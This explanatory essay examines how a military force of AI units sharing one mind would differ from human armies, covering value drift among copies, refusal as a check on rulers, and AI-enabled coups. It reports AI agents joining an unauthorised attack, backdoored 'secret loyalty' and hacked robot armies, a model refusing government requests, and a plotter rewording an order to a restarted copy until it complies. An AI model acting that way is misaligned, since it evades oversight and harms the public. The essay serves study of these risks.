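# How a military force whose units share one mind would differ from human armies

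## What it means for a military force to share one mind

A human army consists of many separate minds, and much of its effort goes into managing them. It has to find recruits and either persuade them that the cause is worth the risk or threaten them into joining. It drills them to act together, pays them, watches for desertion and looting, and punishes soldiers who refuse to shoot or who shoot the wrong people. Commanders plan on the assumption that some officers will misread their orders and a few will quietly ignore them.

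A shared-mind force would lack that separateness. It is a military force whose units all run on copies of one mind, on one pooled mind, or under one controller. A unit is the smallest body that can fight and that the force can lose separately, such as a soldier, a drone or a vehicle. The most likely form is many machines running the same AI model. No such force exists, so claims about how one would behave are inferred from human armies, formal models of war, the drones that armies already fly, and experiments on AI systems. Much of the dispute is over how far this evidence applies to a shared-mind force.

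### Three arrangements

People use "hive mind" to mean that a force's units share values (what they want), information (what they have seen and remember) or decisions (who chooses the next move). Forces of these three kinds would behave quite differently in battle.

| Arrangement | Values | Information | Decisions | When communication fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one mind | The same at the start | Separate | Each copy makes its own | Each copy fights on by the same judgement |
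| Pooled mind | The same only if the pooling goes deep | Shared | In one place or several | Separate minds again, each with part of the knowledge |
| Single controller | Only the controller's matter | Flows to the controller | The controller makes them all | Units stop, or follow a preset rule |

A copy is a separately running instance of the same mind, with the same starting values and abilities but its own recent experience. Suppose a thousand vehicles each carry the same AI model, and each sees only its own stretch of road. If a bridge in the south is down, the northern copy has no information about it, but it can predict unusually well how the southern copy will respond, because it would respond the same way. Jamming stops the copies from sharing news but does not change their goals. Copies with the same values can still hold different beliefs, so two equally loyal copies could fire on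 each other if only one had received the new recognition signal.

The fullest treatment of pooled minds comes from outside military studies. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) pointed out that earlier writers had let software minds copy themselves but had given the copies no special way to share what they learned afterwards. They imagined linking brains directly, much as some 200 to 250 million nerve fibres link the two halves of one brain. Each linked mind could recall whatever the others could consciously recall. The link might carry only occasional exchanges of information, or it might be so complete that only one stream of thought remained. They expected a plain brain-to-brain link to leave a single focus of attention, which would make it hard for an army to fight two battles at once. They also proposed an artificial extension of the brain that would hold the common memory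 while several streams of thought drew on it. Cutting a direct link would leave two minds again, neither with access to what the other knew. All of this is speculation by analogy with patients whose brain halves surgeons have separated. The implants of the time had tens or hundreds of connections, and Sotala and Valpola thought that merging would need millions.

Some writers have seen pooling minds as a cure for mistrust, since linked minds could verify each other's commitment to a common goal. But lighter forms of pooling, such as sharing memories, do not require a common goal. A mind can receive another's memories and keep its own way of thinking, so the units of a force could in principle share all their knowledge and still disagree about what to do.

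Units with a single controller act like limbs of one body, so they don't need to agree with one another. A remotely piloted drone already works this way, with a person as the controller. The 2023 paper *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* notes two weaknesses in this arrangement. The supply of human operators limits how many such weapons a force can use, and an enemy can jam the signal. Designers can program weapons to follow a rule when the signal is lost. In *Will AI Weapons of War Start Communicating with Each Other?*, Michael Klare writes that autonomous American weapons would supposedly return to base if they lost contact with their human supervisors. He doubts that a group of intelligent machines would always comply, but gives no case in which one has disobeyed.

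A real force would probably mix the arrangements. Its units might pool what they see while the radio works and continue as separate copies of the same mind when it fails.

### The claims and the replies

The simplest claim about such a force is that its units would share an ideology, whereas human recruits disagree about politics, religion and the war itself. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggested that a state could staff "an ideologically uniform military" with copies of one trusted software mind, replacing the copies before their views drifted. One reply is that the copies will have different experiences once the fighting starts, so their views may diverge before anyone replaces them. Another accepts the uniformity but notes that if the original mind has a blind spot, every unit has it, so a trick that fools one will fool them all. Engineers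 call this a common-mode failure, in which one fault makes all similar units fail together. Uniformity also doesn't determine which ideology the units share, and Shulman thought that such copies could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent tyranny.

The second claim is that a shared-mind force would be less restrained in war. Rulers who want a massacre or a coup need people to carry it out, and some of those people may refuse. This limit on rulers and commanders, the refusal check, depends on soldiers deciding separately. According to DroneXL, a trade news site relaying another outlet's report, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has warned that AI could let one person direct a vast network of armed drones without the chain of accountable humans that an army now needs. The usual reply starts from the crimes that human troops commit without orders. *The AI Risk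 Spectrum* (2025) sets out the case that machines would choose targets without the fear, anger and battlefield stress behind many war crimes, and could apply humanitarian law more consistently than soldiers do. Both the claim and the reply could be right. The claim concerns ordered violence, which commanders direct against protected people, such as civilians and prisoners. The reply concerns unordered violence, which troops commit against such people on their own account. A shared-mind force might commit almost no unordered violence and still carry out all the violence its commanders ordered.

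The last claim concerns casualty tolerance, the losses that a force, its leaders or its public will accept before giving up an aim. A mind that regards its copies as replaceable has little reason to save any one of them, and Shulman thought that a society of such minds could be much readier to risk mass casualties. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes the human cost of war as a political barrier to starting one, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* concludes that autonomous weapons make war more likely. But a government that has lost only machines has no dead to avenge and may find it easier to let an incident pass. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger now at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told 80,000 Hours in an interview that people will probably have to suffer and die for wars to end. If he is right, a side could lose thousands of machines without being any closer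 to a settlement, and its tolerance for those losses would be a poor predictor of what happens once people start dying.

### Where the argument comes from

The argument has no single founding text. Shulman's paper comes closest, but it is seven pages long, deals mainly with labour markets and competition among software copies of human brains, and gives armies only a few sentences. In a talk at Oxford in January 2010, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he applied the idea to intelligent software generally, which brings it closer to today's AI models. The rest of the argument has to draw on military history for why soldiers obey or flee, political science for why states fight, and engineering for how groups of machines behave.

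Novelists described several of the consequences early. Olaf Stapledon was writing of a "group mind" in 1930. In Orson Scott Card's *Ender's Game* (1985), each queen of the Formics, an insect-like alien species, controls her workers as if they were her limbs, and when she dies they can no longer fight. The queens do not count a worker's death as a killing, and at first they fail to see that each human they destroy is a thinking being. This extends the casualty claim, since indifference to their own losses leads the queens to misjudge the enemy's.

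Ann Leckie's *Ancillary Justice* (2013) is more relevant to the dispute about conduct. Its narrator is the AI of a warship that also acts through many captured human bodies, known as ancillaries, and the novel compares their behaviour with that of human troops. The ancillaries do nothing cruel on their own initiative, but they carry out a massacre on command, while a human soldier elsewhere in the story refuses such an order and dies for it. When someone blocks the ship's communications, each body is cut off from the others and sees only its own part of the town. These stories aren't evidence, but both books are useful because each consistently follows one set of assumptions.

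Military interest came through swarms, which are groups of machines that coordinate with one another instead of each waiting for its own operator. Klare quotes a 2014 report in which Scharre predicted forces that would fight with greater mass, coordination and speed than existing networked ones, and compared them to a wolf pack that threatens its prey from all sides. The machines would exchange data and "vote" on a mode of attack. Klare calls the result a group-mind, but the design requires much less than that. Ants do something similar with very little brainpower each, and a swarm can produce tactics that nobody programmed even if none of its members has loyalties or views on how to treat prisoners.

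In *The Singleton Paradox*, military writer Ben Zweibelson (2023) asks what would become of war if a single dominant AI made the decisions, which is mostly a different subject from a force that shares one mind. He takes the word "singleton" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses it for a single decision-making authority at the highest level of organisation. Zweibelson distinguishes a singleton from swarms, networks and television's hive villains, including a cartoon character he describes as a person spread across many hosts, because humans regularly outwit the villains but nobody could outwit a singleton. For an army, the more useful distinction is rank, since a singleton sits at the top and might command ordinary human soldiers, while a shared-mind force fills the ranks and might serve an ordinary human cabinet.

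Zweibelson's companion article, *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (2023), classifies the relations between people and weapons by the human's position relative to the decision loop. A human in the loop approves each significant act, a human on the loop monitors and can interrupt, and a human behind the loop is too slow to take part. Under a singleton, the machine would make every decision in the loop, and humanity would be subordinate to it.

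In 2023 Zweibelson put AI of that kind decades away, but in *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026) he expects it within a decade. The book opens with an imagined war between two AI systems that may not directly harm humans. On 27 May 2030 an American system takes control of the country's defences, and within twelve hours its Chinese counterpart judges the threat close to certain and strikes. The two destroy each other and nearly all advanced technology, leaving people to live in seventeenth-century conditions. Zweibelson calls this a "phantasmal war", and it is a thought experiment about speed and mistrust between two controllers. No troops appear in it, so we can't learn from it how a shared-mind army would treat a village.

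### How near present swarms come

A weapon can be autonomous without sharing a mind with other weapons. A missile that picks its own target, for example, may share no information with the missile beside it. Armed forces have used groups of AI-guided drones for some years. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* dates the first use of an armed swarm in combat to Israeli operations in May 2021. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says that autonomous weapons have reportedly been used in Libya and Ukraine, and calls the growing role of AI in major conflicts "relatively uncharted territory".

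The single-controller arrangement has the closest real counterpart. DroneXL reports that in January 2026 the Chinese military broadcast footage of one soldier directing 200 fixed-wing drones launched together from several vehicles, in a test by the National University of Defence Technology. The Pentagon is running a contest for swarms that obey spoken commands, with SpaceX among the competitors. DroneXL regards going from 200 drones to 20,000 as an engineering and software problem, which may be true of the number alone. Because the military filmed its own test, the footage is weak evidence of what the drones decided for themselves, and weaker evidence of what they would do under jamming. The controller was also a human being who could have refused to direct them.

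Drones that pass data to one another pool their perception to a limited degree. Swarming across a whole battlefield is still a forecast. *The Singularity Warfare* (2025) quotes Scharre as saying that AI "could enable such a future" and that other militaries might then have to follow to survive.

Copies are the hardest case to judge. Drones of one type commonly run identical software, but it consists of routines for flying and finding targets, and nothing in it corresponds to loyalty or conscience. Drones running a general-purpose AI model would come closer to sharing a mind. DroneXL cites an October 2025 Reuters investigation, which reported that the Chinese military had integrated DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, into drone swarms and robot dogs, but DroneXL does not specify what the model decides in those systems.

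*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sketches how a military might come to share one mind. In its scenario, governments favour drone fleets because they spare soldiers and save money, and drones replace humans as the basic units of the military. Human operators command the fleets remotely at first, as one soldier with 200 drones does, then hand over almost all control as AI systems become better at directing large groups at once.

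## Whether copies of one mind stay in agreement

The claim that a shared-mind force would have one ideology depends on whether copies that start with the same convictions would keep them through a war. Shulman and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this for hypothetical copies of human brains, and experiments on AI models have since provided some evidence.

### Shulman's argument for superorganisms

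Shulman started with brain emulations, software models detailed enough to behave as a particular human brain would. Their owners could copy, save or delete them at any moment. Because a worker's output varies with fatigue, boredom and distraction, an employer would save an emulation at its sharpest, start a copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour, which would make emulations willing to be deleted very profitable. But a copy that cared about its own survival would try to escape. The scheme therefore requires what he called a superorganism, a group of related emulations whose members will each sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

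An emulation's reasons for accepting deletion may depend on its view of survival. Some people hold, with the philosopher Derek Parfit, that psychological continuity is what matters in survival. A survey asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that the traveller dies. An emulation of someone who thinks the traveller survives might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting a night out. Others might regard deletion as death and accept it for a cause. Shulman supposed that a soldier willing to die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments.

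Competition would then favour such minds. In an unregulated market, owners would keep making copies until an emulation's wages barely covered the rent of the computer it ran on. At that point even a modestly more productive lineage could outbid the others for hardware, and superorganisms would crowd out emulations that cared about themselves. A country that banned superorganisms would fall behind countries that allowed them.

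Copies of a saved original are easier to trust because testers can put some of them through staged situations, inspect their software directly, and apply the results to the rest. If the copies were regularly replaced to prevent drift, they could work together without courts or police to enforce their bargains. Shulman thought that even rival states could use this method, by sending joint teams of copies to inspect each other's territory and regularly resetting the inspectors so that they could not pass on military secrets.

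An army would not need the market part of this argument, because a defence ministry chooses which mind to copy. The testing part matters more, because a recruiter who vets one human soldier learns little about the next, while a ministry that had tested one AI model thoroughly would know something about every unit running it, as long as the tests resembled the war. Copies of present AI models are also simpler to replace than emulations. The trained network normally stays the same during use, so restarting a copy clears only what it has accumulated since it began.

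### Hanson's objections

Hanson replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He thought Shulman pictured values as a small file that every part of a large system could consult almost effortlessly, and he doubted that values separate so neatly from the rest of a mind. When parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their values may change along with their skills, and the differences might be hard to find and remove. He also noted that values tend to be more uniform within one brain than across a family or species, and within a team or firm than across a nation. If copies follow that pattern, a squad of them is more likely to stay in agreement than a million.

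Hanson also questioned how much agreement is worth. He granted that coordination can bring huge gains in war, but argued that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". Two units that want the same victory can still block each other on the same road. Hanson thought emulations could get most of Shulman's gains more cheaply through property rights, contracts and trade. That argument applies less to an army, which coordinates mainly by command.

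His objection about learning applies directly to armies. A force that keeps replacing its copies from one central mind loses much of what they have learned. For example, a copy that has watched one village for three weeks might be able to tell the baker's van from a strange one, and replacing it restores agreement but loses that knowledge. If the force lets its copies adapt instead, their separate skills may be hard to merge back into one mind, and the copy that is best on average may be worse at each task than a specialist.

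Shulman's paper contains a partial answer. The owners could save a new version after a copy had learned something useful, or train thousands of copies by different methods and build the next generation from the best. But a copy that has been through three weeks of war is no longer the mind the ministry tested, so the ministry would have to test it again before using it as the new original. The force would also be running two versions until every unit had changed over.

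In a note added to the post, Hanson conceded that copies of one intensively trained worker, doing similar jobs, would find it easier to share values and could coordinate somewhat better. He later argued that societies might turn down some of this gain. Although members of family clans cooperate well, industrial economies had to suppress strong clans because they encourage nepotism and discourage people from moving to new jobs. Firms and cities made up of emulations would be wary of clans of copies for the same reasons. This argument is reasonable for peacetime economies, but a state that expects an attack within a month might well prefer clans of copies.

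A reader commenting on Hanson's post argued that copies that all put the individual first would make a poor superorganism, while minds that agreed only on putting the orders of one command hierarchy above their own lives would make a good one. If that is right, an army needs agreement only on obedience to its commanders, and a shared view of politics or religion adds less than the claim suggests.

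*What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a set of speculative notes, predicts that human clones would be deeply loyal to their clan but still disagree considerably about politics and religion, since people inherit those views only weakly. The analogy to software is loose. Human clones share genes and perhaps an upbringing, while copies of a program also share everything the original had learned, so they would start out much more alike.

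### How copies come apart

Units with the same values can still judge a situation differently. Suppose copies at several checkpoints must each decide whether to fire on an approaching truck, and all of them consider killing civilians nine times worse than letting an attacker through. If *p* is the probability that the truck carries an attacker, the expected harm of firing is 9 × (1 − *p*) and the expected harm of holding fire is *p*, so firing does less harm only when *p* is above 0.9. A copy that saw men load a weapon into the truck might put *p* at 0.95 and fire, while a copy further down the road that saw only the truck might put it at 0.3 and wait.

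The two copies act differently because they have seen different things. Sharing their evidence by radio would fix this, since copies that reason in the same way from the same evidence will arrive at the same probability. But if one copy has been through several ambushes and has come to regard a civilian's death as only three times worse than a missed attacker, its threshold falls to 0.75. If both copies then put *p* at 0.8, that copy fires and the other doesn't, and sharing information won't change that. A commander who sees only that one unit fired and the other waited can't tell whether they had different evidence or different values. This is one reason to take seriously Hanson's worry about the cost of detecting changed values.

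Copies diverge most often because they have observed different things, and these differences are the easiest to repair. Copies can also diverge because they have different instructions. If one is ordered to keep a road open for refugees and another is ordered to stop all vehicles, they will work against each other, even though they share the same values, until a superior decides which order takes priority.

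A copy of an AI model may learn in the field by keeping a record of what has happened to it and consulting that record when it decides. Restarting the copy removes the record and its influence. If engineers instead retrain the model on its experience, the network itself changes, and a restart will not bring back the original. Units retrained separately would gradually stop being copies of one another. A force could keep its units alike by pooling their experience and retraining a single model for all of them, but it would need to test each new version.

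Damage could be harder to notice. A broken sensor gives a copy false observations, and corrupted software or enemy tampering could alter its goals. The undamaged copies might go on predicting its behaviour from their own, with no warning that this no longer worked.

The last cause of disagreement, a goal that refers to whoever holds it, is present from the start. If a thousand copies have the goal "protect me", "me" refers to a different machine for each, and two copies under fire will compete for cover that fits only one. The goal "protect the convoy" does not cause this conflict, because "the convoy" refers to the same thing for every copy. Shulman described this problem in an emulation that cared about her own future selves, including copies made from her, but not about copies made earlier from the same original. Once she had split into two, each would have reason to favour itself over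 the other. He argued that she would want to prevent this in advance, since someone who cares equally about two descendants does best if they also care equally about each other.

A military designer would have the same reason to remove self-referring goals, but probably would not remove self-protection altogether, since a vehicle that does not try to avoid mines would be of little use. The designer could tell each unit to protect itself according to its value to the force. That rule is simple to write, but the copies would have to agree on what each of them was worth, which is again a matter of judgement.

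### Measurements on present AI models

No experiment has followed copies of one mind through a military campaign. Researchers have measured how consistent one language model's answers are and how similar different models' answers are. Most of this evidence concerns text produced on request, and very little concerns conflicts in which a copy has something to lose.

Findings about whether a model's values are stable depend on how researchers measure them. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes a dispute over whether models have stable preferences or preferences that change with the test. When studies gave models political or moral questionnaires written for people, the results changed with the language of the prompt, the order of the questions and the choice of answers. Another method fits a mathematical model of preferences to many comparisons between pairs of options. Preferences measured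 this way were coherent, especially in larger models, and stayed consistent when the questions were translated into seven languages. The paper also reports 97 per cent consistency when the same two options appeared in reverse order. But according to its subtitle, deployment context reshapes a model's preferences and values. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) also found inconsistencies between the value preferences in answers of different lengths.

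Copies of one model can disagree because of their roles as well as through drift. If the model weighs harm differently as a scout than as a medic, copies in those two roles will disagree from the first day, before either has learned anything, though two scouts might still agree perfectly. The ministry could find such differences by testing the model in every role it plans to assign, which would take more work than testing it once.

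Even in one role, a model does not always give the same answer to the same question. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, two models from 2024, to predict which emoji went with a tweet. It asked each question five times, with randomness set low. On more than half of the questions, the five answers were not all the same, although both models were highly consistent on mathematical reasoning.

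The copies may agree more than that result suggests. If one odd answer in five is enough to count as inconsistency, a model that gave its usual answer 87 per cent of the time would be inconsistent on about half of the questions, because 0.87 to the fifth power is about 0.5. But in a force of a thousand copies, 87 per cent agreement would still leave about 130 units doing something else. Choosing an emoji is very different from choosing whom to shoot, and newer models may be steadier. Still, the experiment shows that identical software with identical instructions can give different answers on matters of taste.

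*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known claim that AI models think alike. The researchers took 100 open-ended requests of the kind people really send to chatbots, such as a request for a motto, and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They studied more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail. To measure how similar any two answers were, they used a program that turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Random pairs of answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases, even with settings that encouraged variety.

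Different models were nearly as alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models in the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, produced the same motto word for word. This makes agreement weaker evidence of a shared mind. If models from rival companies give similar answers, two enemy armies might respond almost as similarly as the units of one army do, at least when asked for a motto.

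In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that answers to the same request are partly similar because they share a topic. They collected pairs of answers that expressed different ideas and found that 20 to 32 per cent scored above 0.8 for similarity. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared topic doesn't explain all of the similarity, but nobody had measured how similar human answers to the same requests would be.

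They also re-examined the original paper's best-known example, in which 25 models asked for a metaphor about time seemed to offer only two, a river and a weaver. In their own sample of 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5 per cent used the river and 13.6 per cent used the weaver, but many rarer images also appeared. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Rewording the request reliably made the answers more varied.

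That last result may matter most to the argument about armies, because copies that agree under one set of instructions may differ under another. A commander could give every unit the same wording to keep them in agreement, or vary the wording to get more than one plan. Neither paper measured values, and a model that always describes time as a river could still be inconsistent about whether to fire on a truck.

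Observations of many copies acting at once are rare. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents joined an unauthorised attack, and that about 95 per cent of those involved ran the same model. Over 90 per cent of the agents already active on their shared message board took part. Most of the agents that did not join were therefore not already active on the board, and they cannot be counted as copies that refused.

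### Which arrangement supports the claim

Units run by a single controller do stay in agreement, but only because one mind is involved. If the controller changes its mind, the whole force changes course.

If the units pooled what they see, they would settle a disagreement about the truck but not one about how much a civilian's life counts. So only the deepest and most speculative kind of pooling would support the claim about ideology.

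An army of copies would share one mind in the sense proponents intend, with many separate soldiers holding the same convictions. The case for this is strong when the copies have just started, have the same role and instructions, and have no goals that refer to the individual copy. It weakens as they take on different roles and learn from different experiences. Replacing them often can restore agreement, but only by discarding some of what they have learned. Even so, copies would have to diverge a great deal to become as divided as human recruits are from the start. How fast they would diverge in combat is unknown, because experiments so far have covered only a few answers and a war can last for years.

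## Refusing orders when every unit decides alike

If copies of one mind agree about most things, they will tend to agree about whether to obey an order. The risk of refusal restrains rulers because they need other people to carry out their orders, and an army whose units decide alike would change that restraint. David Hume wrote in 1741 that a sultan could drive his subjects like cattle but had to lead his guards by their opinion. If the guards refused, he had nobody left to force them.

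### When soldiers have refused

The historical cases are direct evidence about people but only an analogy for machines. In those cases, refusal failed as a check on orders at least as often as it worked.

On 16 March 1968 American infantry killed hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam, 347 by the US Army's count and 504 by the Vietnamese count. A few infantrymen refused to shoot. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between a group of villagers and the soldiers approaching them, and told his two crewmen to fire on the Americans if they attacked. He had about a dozen people flown to safety, and his protests to his superiors helped to end the killing, though most of the victims were already dead by then.

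The historian Christopher Browning studied a German unit, Reserve Police Battalion 101, in *Ordinary Men* (1992). On 13 July 1942 its commander told nearly 500 men that they were to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, a Polish village, and offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen accepted. Others asked to stop or slipped away once the shooting began, and Browning estimated that 10 to 20 per cent of the men assigned to shoot dropped out. The rest killed about 1,500 people that day. The men who declined were not seriously punished, yet the battalion went on to take part in the deaths of at least 83,000 Jews.

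The check worked better in Moscow in August 1991, when senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into the city. They needed to take the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin and a large crowd were holding out. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit decided against storming it, several army commanders held back, and some tank crews joined the defenders. The coup collapsed on its third day. Participants disagree about whether the plotters ever gave a final order to attack, so the plotters' own hesitation may also have contributed to the collapse.

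When an officer refuses an order, rulers can also look for someone more willing. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the protesters in Beijing's Tiananmen Square. The leadership replaced him, and the army carried out the order.

Nobody has a reliable count of how often soldiers' refusals have stopped an order. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar note in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) that more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and in each the plotters found enough people to cooperate. Some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

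### The odds when units decide together

Suppose an order needs all 20 units to carry it out, and each unit has a 10 per cent chance of refusing. If the units decide independently, the chance that all 20 accept is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 12 per cent. If one mind decides for all of them, the chance is 90 per cent.

Now suppose the commanders can carry out the order unless a majority of units refuses, so blocking it takes 11 refusals. Independent units would block it less than one time in a million, while units that share one mind would still block it 10 per cent of the time.

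| Refusals needed to block the order | Chance that 20 independent units block it | Chance that one mind blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 10% |
| 2 | 61% | 10% |
| 4 | 13% | 10% |
| 5 | 4% | 10% |
| 11 | Less than 0.0001% | 10% |

Both forces average two refusals. When units decide independently, one, two or three of them refuse about three-quarters of the time, while in the force with one mind, either all 20 units refuse or none do.

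A shared mind therefore weakens refusal as a check most where one refusal would be enough to stop an order. One refusal can stop a plot that needs the signals officer, the gate guard and every tank crew. The same is true of some decisions in a nuclear crisis, where single officers have prevented escalation. At Józefów, the battalion could carry out the massacre without the men who dropped out. A single mind with the same average reluctance would probably have carried out that order too, but there would have been some chance that it refused and stopped the massacre completely.

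Human soldiers don't decide independently either. In Moscow each commander who held back made it safer for the next to do the same, and at Józefów many men kept shooting partly because their comrades did. Correlation measures how far one unit's decision predicts another's, from 0 for fully independent units to 1 for a single mind. Suppose each of 20 units has a one in ten chance of refusing an order, and there is a one in ten chance that they all decide as one rather than separately, which is a correlation of 0.1. A majority then blocks the order about 1 per cent of the time, more than ten thousand times as often as with full independence. The large refusals in history probably happened because soldiers influenced one another.

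Decisions by copies of a real AI model would have a correlation somewhat below 1, since identical copies can answer the same question differently. There is little evidence on how often they would split over a military order. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* describes a test in which Vals AI, an evaluation firm, showed models computer-generated battlefield scenes and asked them to mark military targets. Given plain requests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71 per cent of responses. Because the scenes varied, this inconsistency is weak evidence that the model's copies would divide over a single order.

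The calculation also leaves out an advantage that copies give to a plotter. A general who sounds out his officers about a coup risks being reported by one of them. If he had a private copy of the army's mind, he could give it the order, see whether it refused, restart it and try another wording. Even if the mind refused nine wordings in ten, 20 independent attempts would give him an 88 per cent chance of finding one that worked. Real attempts would not be independent, so the figure is only illustrative. A wording that worked on the copy would probably work on most of the army.

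### Coups without soldiers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove refusal as a check on rulers, because a ruler could replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal to one person. They don't expect AI to be slavishly loyal by default, and they think there will be pressure to make military systems obey the law, but they worry that this pressure may give way in a crisis.

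In one of their scenarios, tension grows between two powers, and military officials buy robots to replace human soldiers. The head of state insists that, as commander-in-chief, he must be able to give the robots orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but in the rush to deploy, nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will obey his illegal orders in some circumstances. He or a later head of state could then use them to stage a coup, even if nobody intended one when the army bought them.

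In another of their scenarios, someone inside an AI company trains the systems to have a secret loyalty. Such an army would pass its tests and follow ordinary orders until that person told it to do otherwise. Every unit would then refuse the government's orders, as in the total refusal shown in the table, and obey that person instead. A third route is hacking, because if most of the machines share the same software, an attacker may need only a few vulnerabilities to capture most of them.

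All of this assumes AI that is far more capable than today's and can control robots that fully replace soldiers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar called that plausible within five or ten years of 2025. Their scenarios are illustrations, and no coup has happened this way. But the danger could arise in a partly automated army, because some coups have needed only a few battalions.

Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026) reports a warning from Anthropic's Dario Amodei that rests on the same argument. He said a single leader might control ten million drones. In the Chinese test described earlier, one soldier directed 200 drones. At that ratio, ten million drones would need 50,000 operators, any of whom could refuse, so Amodei's warning applies only once drones no longer need operators.

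### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government went to court over the related question of whether a supplier may limit what an army does with its AI. The main facts are in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of national security systems.

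Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The argument is that voters can hold an elected commander-in-chief accountable for how the army fights, but not a software company. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, also raised a practical concern, claiming in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during an operation. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, similarly objected that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

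Amodei answered that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, but that Claude could not yet do these two things safely. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. In remarks broadcast by WBUR (2026), he called today's AI "nowhere near reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, and added that a large drone army with no human soldiers choosing targets raised a question of oversight.

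The ban on autonomous warfare was a contract clause and did not make Claude refuse anything. The district court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the clause and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude or change a model once it was in use. The clause supported refusal as a check indirectly, by keeping humans, who can refuse, in the decision to kill.

In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The Pentagon said that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that a federal appeals court in Washington found this concern reasonable. To a commander, then,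 the capacity to refuse can be a defect, even when nobody built it in with hostile intent.

The courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September, the appeals court upheld a separate designation by two votes to one, treating the dispute as one over contract terms. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

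Whoever wins, the dispute has shown how quickly a government can plan to replace one AI model with another. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified work to other models. By May, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight other companies in its classified systems, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho). The Chinese leadership replaced one general in 1989, but no government could replace a whole human army within months because it disliked its soldiers' scruples. It might be able to replace an army whose soldiers were all copies of one model.

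Changing suppliers doesn't necessarily remove the limits. OpenAI's contracts also prohibit using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Still, the risk of losing government business gives developers a reason to leave safeguards out, as seventeen former national security officials argued in a court filing described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

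### A mind built to refuse

The most direct reply to the coup argument is that designers could give the shared mind a conscience. If they succeeded, every unit would decline to take part in a massacre, as only a dozen or so men did at the start in Józefów. Human soldiers have refused such orders so unreliably that this could be a large improvement.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. It says that people seizing power illegitimately have always needed help from many others, such as soldiers and officials, and that AI could make those helpers unnecessary. It therefore asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" and to refuse to help with such power grabs, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It also warns that copies of one model make highly correlated choices, so consistent mistakes compound.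 But Anthropic says that the constitution covers its general-access models and that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it, so an army might receive a version trained by other rules.

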